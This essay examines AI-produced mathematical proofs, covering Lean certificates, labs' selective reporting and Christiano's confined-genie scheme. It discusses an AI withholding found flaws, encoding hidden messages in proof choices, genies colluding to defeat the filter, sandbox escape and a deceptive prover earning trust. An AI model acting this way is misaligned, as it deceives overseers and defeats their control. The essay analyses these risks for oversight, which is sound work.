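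Suppose overseers ask an AI to look for a flaw in the software that confines AI systems, and they require a machine-checked demonstration of any flaw it reports. A demonstrated flaw is real whatever the AI's motives, but if the AI reports nothing, its motives matter. Say the overseers initially put the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent, and a sincere search would find an existing flaw 80 per cent of the time. If a sincere search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17 per cent. If the AI would have hidden any flaw it found, it would have reported nothing either way, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

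A machine-checked proof is equally good evidence whether or not the AI that wrote it is honest, but when the AI returns no proof, what we can conclude depends entirely on its honesty. This is a problem for using AI systems to check safety, because the reassuring answer there is often "I found nothing".

Overseers can test whether a system is withholding flaws by planting some they already know about and counting how many it reports. They can also give the same task to a different system, ideally one from another developer, because its failures are less likely to coincide with the first system's. Finally, they can ask for a proof that no flaw exists, so that a report of no flaws comes with a certificate too.

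People who publish AI proofs leave things out as well. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called them "a selection" and gave a cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison, who took this as the cost of each problem, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. In September, OpenAI announced more than 100 further results without saying what they were. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the model's training began on 28 August, less than four weeks before that announcement.

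The October release was more open, since it included the number of problems attempted. Neither 18 per cent (722 manuscripts divided by 4,000 problems) nor about 9 per cent (372 families divided by 4,000) is the model's success rate, because several manuscripts can concern one problem and staff may have left out correct solutions that they found uninteresting. Some published proofs may also be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

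Techno-Science also reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation. For the others, a reader can't tell whether nobody tried to formalise the proof or somebody tried and failed because a step was false. A failure of that kind would be a strong reason to doubt the manuscript. OpenAI has promised more formalisations, but a list of failed attempts would be more useful to a referee.

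A theorem with a sound proof is true even if the company hid many failures. But selective reporting makes it harder to estimate what the model can do, or how often its unchecked work is right. A company could make such estimates possible by publishing a digital fingerprint of its problem list before a run, then releasing the list with the outcome for every problem. This would expose what the company left out, but detecting what the model itself withheld would still require the tests above.

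### What the system did during the search

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Thomas Bloom corrected him. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, which is useful but not the same as solving the problems. If someone had formalized the proofs from those papers in Lean, the certificates would have been the same whether GPT-5 had invented the proofs or looked them up.

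OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in its October 2026 catalogue came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, who later logged the checks on the Riemann Hypothesis proof, advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI lists exceptions to its standard procedure, including the theorem that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The repository has Lean code for that theorem, but what a kernel checks in that code doesn't depend on which procedure OpenAI followed.

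Other complaints concern the material the models used. An academic suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work for the Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times reports that the company denies this. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts also accused the company of misconduct over the August results. The Lean certificates for those results can't settle such a dispute, because the kernel accepts a valid proof whether its ideas are borrowed or new.

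*A Modest Proposal*, a September 2026 post on the Columbia mathematics blog, argues that people who use AI agents should document the agents, their training data, the prompts and the dates. Experimental scientists already have to describe how they got a result, partly so that others can repeat the experiment. Mathematicians have never needed such a rule because anyone can check a proof without knowing its origin. Documentation would help settle disputes about priority and let others learn the methods. But it would require companies to disclose what they regard as trade secrets, so outsiders may have to rely on auditors instead.

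The "Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe", an old thought experiment that may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is an extreme case of harmful conduct in pursuit of a proof. People ask a powerful AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. It does this without malice, because more hardware improves its chance of finding a proof and its goal gives no weight to anything else.

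Even if the search succeeds and every kernel accepts the valid proof, the expansion might continue. If the AI's goal is to be as certain as possible, it has a reason to keep adding computers, because there is always a small chance that the checker made a mistake, and running another check on another computer would reduce that chance slightly.

The real proof of November 2026 involved nothing like this, and current provers usually work within a budget that people set. The scenario is a poor forecast because it assumes a system that pursues one goal without limit and has the power to do so. It is still a good test of certificates, because the certificate is perfect even though the outcome could hardly be worse. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case in which agents' success on a test did not show how they had behaved.

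Evidence about conduct comes from logs and from restrictions on what a system can reach, and both have gaps. Kang and Kim point out that a sandbox is a monitor that blocks only the actions that pass through it, so overseers must also know that there is no other way out. A log also records only the channels that somebody thought to watch. When a system has few channels, people can list them and check each one, so a prover that can only receive a statement and return a file is much easier to supervise than one that can install software and search the web.

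### What else a valid proof can carry

Most theorems have many valid proofs, and the prover chooses which one to submit. The proof that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even can unpack the hypothesis about either number first, and it can use a + b as its witness or, with an extra step, b + a. These two choices give four valid files, so the prover could send one of four messages. In general, k independent yes-or-no choices can carry k bits.

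A long proof has room for a hidden message, which might be aimed at human readers or at another AI system that reads the file. The Riemann Hypothesis library has about 17 million lines. If its author had one free binary choice in every hundred lines, the choices could encode 170,000 bits, enough for about 3,500 words of plain English. This figure is only meant to give a sense of scale, and there is no sign that the library contains a hidden message.

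Some of this is easy to remove. Exporting the proof objects for a replay already strips out comments and layout. A program could also replace every name with a number. But the order of the lemmas and the choice of witnesses are part of the mathematics, and changing them means writing a different proof. Overseers who distrust the author completely could delete the file after the check and keep only the verdict.

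### Christiano's genie

A strong reply to these worries is to accept them and give a distrusted system only problems whose answers a program can check. People may then not need to know what the system wants. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest version of this argument.

He imagines a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together, hates humanity, and is trapped in a bottle. It can communicate only through a filter that its owner controls. The owner can destroy it or release it into another world, where it can't affect ours. The genie cares more about being released than about harming people. The owner can also summon new genies at will.

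In Christiano's first attempt, the filter lets out only valid answers, such as a correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the owner destroys any genie that fails to supply one. He rejects this approach because a valid proof could still encode a threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

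His second attempt limits the output to one bit. The genie gives its proof to the filter, which reports only whether the proof is valid. The genie can't fake a "yes", because the filter requires a valid proof, and it can't signal through timing, because the filter always reports after exactly ten minutes. If the answer is "yes", the owner knows that a proof exists but doesn't have it.

The owner recovers a whole proof from such reports by asking a series of questions and summoning a new genie for each. Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and a theorem's only valid proofs of three or fewer digits are 011 and 110.

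| Question to a new genie | Valid proofs it could submit | Filter's report |
|---|---|---|
| Can you find a proof of length 1? | None | No |
| Of length 2? | None | No |
| Of length 3? | 011, 110 | Yes |
| Of length 3, starting with 0? | 011 | Yes |
| Starting with 00? | None | No |
| Starting with 01? | 011 | Yes |
| Starting with 010? | None | No |
| Starting with 011? | 011 | Yes |

The owner gets 011, the shortest proof and the first in alphabetical order. A genie that would have preferred to send 110 could not change this. Some genies die because they received an impossible question, but a genie with no valid proof can't affect the result.

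This takes about two questions per digit, which is slow for a long proof. Christiano also describes a faster version. For a proof up to a trillion digits long, about 40 questions can find the length, since each can halve the remaining range. The owner then adds random conditions, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs, until only one valid proof meets them all. Finding the right number of conditions takes about 40 more questions. The last genie has to send the entire proof, but only one proof can pass the filter, so the genie still has no choice about which one to send.

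### Where the scheme breaks

A genie can lie only by withholding a proof that it has. Christiano proposed to deter this with the threat of destruction. He argued that the scheme would work for any AI that valued human generosity now above world domination later, such as one that cared only about whether somebody pressed a reward button before a punishment button. He thought such an AI should be far easier to build than one that shares human values.

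Commenters replied that the genies might cooperate. In the example, the genie asked about proofs starting with 0 could stay silent. The filter would report "no", the owner would ask for proofs starting with 1, and the genies would still get 110 out. The silent genie would be destroyed, and Christiano first answered that no genie would accept that for the sake of the others. But one commenter suggested that genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which one would have to make the sacrifice. They would not need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do.

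Christiano came to agree that his argument had a gap, because he had no way to prove a theorem of the form "a rational agent will do X". He later added a note to the post, "This scheme doesn't work at all", and directed readers to comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it. He also wrote in a comment that he had not defined the problem precisely enough. He had already said in the original post that he did not think confining a hostile AI was a good idea, and that he was studying the question as practice for designing safe systems.

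The failure affects only part of the scheme. If the filter is sound, whatever comes out is still a valid proof, even if all the genies conspire. But the owner can no longer be sure that a "no" is honest or that no genie chose the proof. Christiano had to rely on incentives for these two problems, omission and content, because the proof checker couldn't help with them.

Other commenters criticized the filter. One objected that the scheme moves all the difficulty into writing a program that a much cleverer adversary cannot manipulate, and another asked when anyone had last released important software without a flaw. One commenter wrongly claimed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. The theorem is about statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, and a checker only has to go through the finite proof it receives.

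The practical objection was valid. A defender of the scheme first recalled that very good code has about one error per million lines, then revised the estimate to one per 10,000. At that rate, the 8,000 lines of Lean's main kernel would contain roughly one error. In the summer of 2026, people and AI systems found five soundness faults in Lean. Checkers with a soundness proof, such as con-leche, have made the filter much stronger than anything available in 2010, but the genie in the story would also be a stronger attacker than any Lean has faced.

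Christiano's scheme also depends on assumptions unrelated to proof checking. The owner chooses every question, so the genie doesn't pick the theorem. The post also assumes a bottle that prevents the genie from doing anything else while it searches for a proof. A company that gives a prover internet access can still check its proofs, but it hasn't contained the prover in this way.

### Does a narrow task make intent irrelevant?

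Someone might accept all this and still argue that an AI is a tool like a calculator, and that its intent doesn't matter so long as people choose the task and keep it narrow. A mathematician writes down a statement, the system looks for a proof, and the kernel checks it.

The argument holds for the truth of the theorem, but it doesn't cover the search for a proof. "Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" is about as narrow as a task can be, and in the catastrophe scenario people chose that task. A narrow task limits what people ask for and grade, but not what a capable system may do to complete it.

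One could add the missing limit to the task by telling the system to prove the hypothesis without leaving the sandbox. That limit seems much easier to specify than everything people care about. But the kernel checks only the proof. Whether the system stayed in the sandbox depends on everything it did, so overseers have to establish that by other means.

The calculator comparison works better for a narrow system than for a narrow task. A program that can only turn a formal statement into a candidate proof, on a computer with no network connection and a fixed time limit, has few ways to act on a bad aim. It could withhold proofs, hide messages in them, or look for bugs in the checker. Overseers can reduce the risk of hidden messages by discarding the proof file, and the risk from bugs by using several checkers. If they also draw no conclusions from the program's failure to find a proof, its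 intent hardly matters.

Much of the mathematics of 2026 came instead from general models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, which also write software and use tools. They remain general systems even when their task is as narrow as proving a theorem.

Even a perfectly contained search can return a harmful answer if people specify the problem badly. Christiano notes that his scheme protects the owner from an answer that the genie picked because it is harmful, but not from a problem whose typical answer is harmful. For example, he says, almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity. This is a minor concern for theorems about numbers, but it would be a serious one for a system that designs drugs or software to a formal specification, because a specification that leaves out a danger may allow many designs that have it.

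People are also likely to extend their trust from one task to the next. A company that has seen a model produce hundreds of valid proofs may let it run experiments or review other models' work, where no kernel can check the result. The deceptive prover at the start of this section submitted an honest proof to gain this kind of trust. Its intent did not affect the proof's validity, but would greatly affect how the prover did those other tasks.

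## Knowing that a theorem is true without understanding its proof

The day after Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, several specialists had run it without errors. None of them understood it yet, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*. They had good grounds to believe the hypothesis was true but could not explain why.

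Two proofs that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6 illustrate the difference. One checks the starting numbers 0 to 5, which is enough because adding 6 to the starting number doesn't change the product's remainder on division by 6. The products are 0, 6, 24, 60, 120 and 210, all multiples of 6. The other uses the fact that among three consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even.

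A kernel would accept either proof. But the argument about multiples also lets a reader see that the product of four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 24, because one of them is a multiple of 4, another is even and at least one is a multiple of 3. Someone who had seen only the six products would have no reason to guess 24, and would have to check 24 new cases to prove it.

### The four-colour theorem and "Simon says"

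After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, philosophers began to argue about proofs that nobody can read. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it had to contain one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, and that each arrangement would allow a smaller map that also needed five, which is a contradiction. A computer took about 1,200 hours to check the arrangements.

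Thomas Tymoczko, in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), argued as follows:

1. A proof in the traditional sense is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can read through it and check all of it.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of this proof.
3. Mathematicians accept the theorem anyway, and they accept that part because they believe the program and the machine are reliable.
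4. That belief rests on experience, like a physicist's trust in an instrument.

Tymoczko concluded that anyone who calls the four-colour theorem a theorem has changed the meaning of "proof" and let experiment into mathematics. He illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. Their greatest colleague, Simon, proves many theorems that the others check, then starts to justify new results with the words "Simon says", and the others accept these too. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

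An AI company that announces a theorem without a proof is asking the public to take its word that the theorem is true. Publishing a Lean proof removes the need to trust the company, but readers still have to trust the checker, and Tymoczko's fourth premise applies to that trust.

Paul Teller's reply, "Computer Proof" (1980), disputes the first premise. He argued that surveying is how people find out that something is a proof, and that something may be a proof even if nobody can survey it. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, asked The Indian Express whether a theorem that someone proves "in the woods" counts as proven if nobody can understand it. On Teller's view it does, although perhaps nobody can know that it does.

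Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, pointed out that calculations by hand depend on experience too. A mathematician who adds a long column of figures trusts that the figures on the page haven't changed and that her attention didn't lapse. If such trust makes a result empirical, much of mathematics was empirical before computers. They are right that the two kinds of calculation differ in degree, and the computer can be the more reliable one, as when a computer check confirmed a proof of the Kepler conjecture that referees had been unable to certify.

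### Whether a computer can give a priori knowledge

A priori knowledge rests on reasoning, not observation. For example, people know that the sum of two even numbers is even without counting pebbles. Tyler Burge argued in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) that someone can learn the four-colour theorem from a computer and still know it a priori.

His argument starts from what people learn from each other. He held that we are entitled to accept what someone presents to us as true, if we understand it and have no reason for doubt, because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source and reason aims at truth. We receive the message through our eyes and ears, but our justification for accepting it doesn't come from them, just as seeing the ink on a page doesn't make a proof empirical. We can be entitled to accept a computer's output in the same way, because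 people built their own reasoning into the program. This entitlement doesn't guarantee that what we accept is true, and a reader who hears about a bug in the program needs further evidence.

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey extended this to AI in "Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity" (2024). They agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, whose program automated steps that people could take themselves. A language model is different because nobody can recognise human forms of reasoning in its computation, so its output alone does not give a priori knowledge. But they argue that people can gain such knowledge by attaching a proof checker that automates human checking, even when the model is opaque and the proof is too long to read. Process independence likewise separates the prover from the check.

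Anna-Sara Malmgren challenged Burge's starting point in "Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?" (2006). She argued that part of our reason for believing what someone tells us is our belief that they said it, which we hold only because we heard or read it. Similarly, most people's reason for believing the Riemann Hypothesis includes the fact that several kernels accepted a particular file on particular computers.

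The dispute is over whether that fact is part of the reason or only gives access to it. An overseer can leave the question open, because "a priori" describes the kind of justification, not its strength. The kernel flaws of summer 2026 therefore matter as much on Burge's account as on Malmgren's.

### What people learn from a proof by using it

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against the formal verification of software. Because mathematicians rarely write formal derivations, they said, confidence in a theorem must come from colleagues reading its proof, retelling it in seminars, simplifying it, generalising it and using it in other fields, where a mistake would eventually cause trouble. They thought formal verifications were too long and dull for anyone to do this with them, and so deserved less confidence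 than ordinary proofs.

One reply is that a kernel finds invalid steps more reliably than a seminar does. Mathematicians also now apply their social scrutiny to kernels and formal statements. Volunteers try to break existing kernels, write new ones and argue over the statements, so a weak checker would not last long.

This reply doesn't address another of the paper's arguments. In a hypothetical case, a programmer submits a program to an automatic verifier and returns several hours later to find the message "VERIFIED". He now knows that the program meets its specification, but not how far he can depend on it or within what limits it will work. Colleagues who simplify a proof and try it on new cases learn its limits as well as whether it is correct.

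In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes his rejection of any "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the result, and that few doubted it was true.

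His evidence came partly from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they thought he was close to finishing it. He didn't believe the ideas had run out, and blamed their leaving partly on papers that were hard for outsiders to learn from. When he moved to three-dimensional geometry, he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and that field grew.

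Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who in 1993 had cited his work in geometry as a cautionary example. They complained that he had shared a great insight without a complete written proof, and that this had blocked others, who could neither rely on the result nor get credit for proving it. Understanding therefore doesn't replace a checked proof. Thurston's premise about the aim of mathematics is also a value judgment, and an engineer who only needs the theorem may not share it.

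On 20 November 2026, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI over almost 12 years. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records that about eight hours later Vakil reported problems that readers had found with the help of AI models. Masullo called the draft unfit for submission. Alpöge's readers know that the theorem holds and are still looking for the explanation, while Masullo can explain his approach to colleagues, who don't know whether it proves the theorem.

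### What Alpöge understood, and how mathematicians reacted

Alpöge understood part of his proof. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began working in earnest on 6 October, tried several approaches, and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several techniques. In his announcement letter, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he chose two ideas to combine in a simplified setting and then guided the work to the corresponding real setting. After that, Claude moved ahead of him.

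He gave one example for specialists. Sergei Stepanov had proved an analogue of the hypothesis using functions that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Claude suggested imitating it with theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and chaining about √X of them to study the primes up to X. Alpöge could follow and admire this idea, but he acknowledged that the proof also uses methods outside his field that he does not fully understand. Mint reported that he described himself as presenting the proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

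Clubic adds that he felt guilty about releasing the result without an explanation and promised to write one. He had also said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure many outlets repeated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the page count had been a joke and apologised.

Some mathematicians thought he should have waited. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects other reactions. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal wanted an intelligible account before any announcement. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics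 is about asking "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

Delaying a proof's release also has drawbacks. OpenAI held back its Yang–Mills proof while experts studied it, and mathematicians criticised the delay as secrecy. Alpöge released everything, so others could start explaining the proof the next day.

Terence Tao's objection is broader than this one release. In a Caltech lecture on 9 October, he said that optimising blindly for solving problems had become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", The Indian Express reported. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. Mathematicians learn from failed attempts and partial progress, and a machine that reaches the answer too quickly cuts this exploration short. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,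 Tao said in March that the Riemann Hypothesis was prized partly because its solution would need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. After Alpöge's announcement, Tao said that "almost nothing" had been learned mathematically and compared the method to strip-mining, The New Indian Express reported.

The argument assumes that people stop exploring a problem once it is solved. Mathematicians did not stop exploring the Riemann Hypothesis, whose proof attracted a crowd of them within days. The assumption is more plausible for less famous results. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* reports that about a dozen problems in Tao's own area had recently been solved and that he had not had time to read all the proofs. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, wept after finding 16 problems he had worked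 on for years among OpenAI's October manuscripts.

Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes an open letter in which twenty-five leading mathematicians made a similar case. They called problem-solving a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warned that AI's ideas would never become fully alive unless mathematicians were willing to develop them. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has passed 1,000 members according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026), goes further. Its "vegetarian" members refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers with chatbots, and its "vegans" keep AI out of their research altogether.

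Kevin Buzzard's position is between these camps. He told the Royal Society meeting in October that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reported. But he also praised Claude's 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem for showing that formal proof files are "robust enough to be built upon", according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. People had understood the proof of Fermat's theorem for decades before Claude formalised it, whereas the Riemann certificate came before an explanation.

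Others welcome certified results without an explanation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that it can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to be confident in it. Verification lets people rely on the result in the meantime. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, compared the upheaval to the arrival of the calculator in an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. He said the calculator probably upset people who did sums in their heads but was good for humanity. The comparison is only partly fair, because most people who use a calculator know what addition is and can tell when an answer is absurd, whereas very few could do the same with a theorem from the Riemann library.

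### Why overseers need more than the truth

An overseer who cannot follow a result has trouble judging what it makes possible. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is, roughly, that for certain puzzles with n yes-or-no unknowns, the time any method needs grows exponentially with n. Nobody could tell from even a perfect certificate of the disproof whether their own software could now run faster. A method could refute the hypothesis by being faster on ordinary puzzles, or only on puzzles too large for any computer. Somebody has to understand the method in the proof to find out which it is.

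Understanding a proof also matters when people extend its result, though the Riemann proof complicates this. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of some larger number systems, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. This was nine days after the original release, long before anyone could have mastered the whole argument. An independent check confirmed that the Lean code compiles and uses exactly three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems that nobody has formalised in Lean. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so people must still confirm that each one matches the theorem it cites.

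In mathematics, the kernel catches invalid extensions, and understanding matters most where axioms and definitions are introduced. But an engineer who adapts an AI's certified design to a hotter climate or a larger load may have no kernel to check the new case. Without knowing which features made the design safe, she can't tell which ones she can safely change.

Tao raised this worry about other fields in a talk on 16 October. According to IThome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, he thinks the danger is relatively contained in pure mathematics, where formal tools can check proofs. He worries more about power grids, air traffic control, drug research and chip design, where an AI might satisfy the mathematical model by exploiting a loophole in it.

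Suppose an AI plans how to run a power grid, and a kernel certifies that no cheaper plan keeps every line within its rated load. The plan might still run one line at its limit every hour of the year, because the model leaves out wear. Engineers who understood why the plan was cheap would notice this and correct the model. Those with only the certificate would know that the plan was optimal under the model, but would be less likely to notice that the model omitted wear.

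Companies can also choose questions badly on a larger scale. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warns that researchers may come to favour questions that suit AI techniques (The Indian Express, *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, 2026). Mathematicians who don't understand a field's recent results are poorly placed to identify its neglected questions.

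### Recovering an explanation afterwards

The best answer to all these worries is that a certified proof remains available for people and AI systems to shorten, study and explain later. The kernel can confirm that each shorter version still proves the same theorem. Mathematicians tested this idea on the Riemann proof within days.

| Version | Released | Size | Checked by kernels? |
|---|---|---|---|
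| Original Lean proof | 20 November | about 17.4 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | No |
| Lean proof, readable edition | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Lean proof, compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Exposition by the project rh-lean-roadmap | by early December | 1,687 pages | No |
| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | by early December | 1,155 pages | No |

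Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to make the two shorter Lean proofs. Alpöge had acknowledged that his code contained many unnecessary developments and predicted that others would massively simplify the argument. He was right about the length, since the compact edition is 99.6 per cent shorter than the original and proves the same five theorems. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had six kernels check the compact edition, which took five hours.

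Shortening a proof and making it readable are different tasks. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, because a reader needs intermediate steps and names that a kernel doesn't. At 50 lines to a page, the readable edition would still fill 6,000 pages.

The most useful explanation so far is Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a working guide he wrote with three AI systems in the style of classical number theory. It covers only the original zeta function. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates, which it proves from the published literature. The main inequality depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the theorem is still certified, but the guide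 doesn't yet explain to a reader why those thirteen hypotheses hold.

Even so, this is progress. Root.cz describes Rubinstein's 15-step summary of the core argument, which connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in absolute value must be 0. A number theorist can apply that idea to another problem, which nobody could have done with the 17 million lines.

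The two long expositions follow the Lean proof more closely, but AI systems wrote much of them and no one has completed an independent human review. A kernel cannot review them instead, for the same reason that it could not verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. An early draft may contain an explanation that is persuasive and wrong, and readers would be less likely to suspect it because of the certificate.

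In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and colleagues simplified the proof of the four-colour theorem and cut the number of arrangements that had to be checked to 633. They still needed a computer to check them, more than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof. Some theorems may have no short explanation, and AI systems could now find many more of them.

Recovering an explanation from a proof also depends on somebody wanting to do it. The Riemann Hypothesis attracted experts and computing power at once, and the several hundred results in OpenAI's October catalogue have to share the experts and computing power that remain. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* describes Tao's proposal to build automatically generated libraries of rough proofs for people to refine. That would put the unexplained results in one place, but somebody would still have to choose which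 to explain first. For an overseer, results with immediate applications should come first, because an explanation that arrives years after people have started to use a result is too late to inform the decision to use it.

A later explanation of a proof does not provide all the benefits of a human proof. Tao notes that in proving a theorem, researchers also become experts, survey the surrounding mathematics and record dead ends. The final Lean proof preserves none of the dead ends from Alpöge and Claude's six weeks of work, though their logs might, if Anthropic kept and published them.

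Readers need more than an impression of clarity to judge an explanation. Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician, argued in "Understanding Proofs" (2008) that to understand a proof is to have certain abilities, such as applying its method elsewhere. On that view, one can test an AI-written account by asking its readers questions it does not answer, such as which assumption they could drop or whether the method works for a new case. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports that Tao and others want universities to rely more on oral defences, where examiners can ask students this kind of question.
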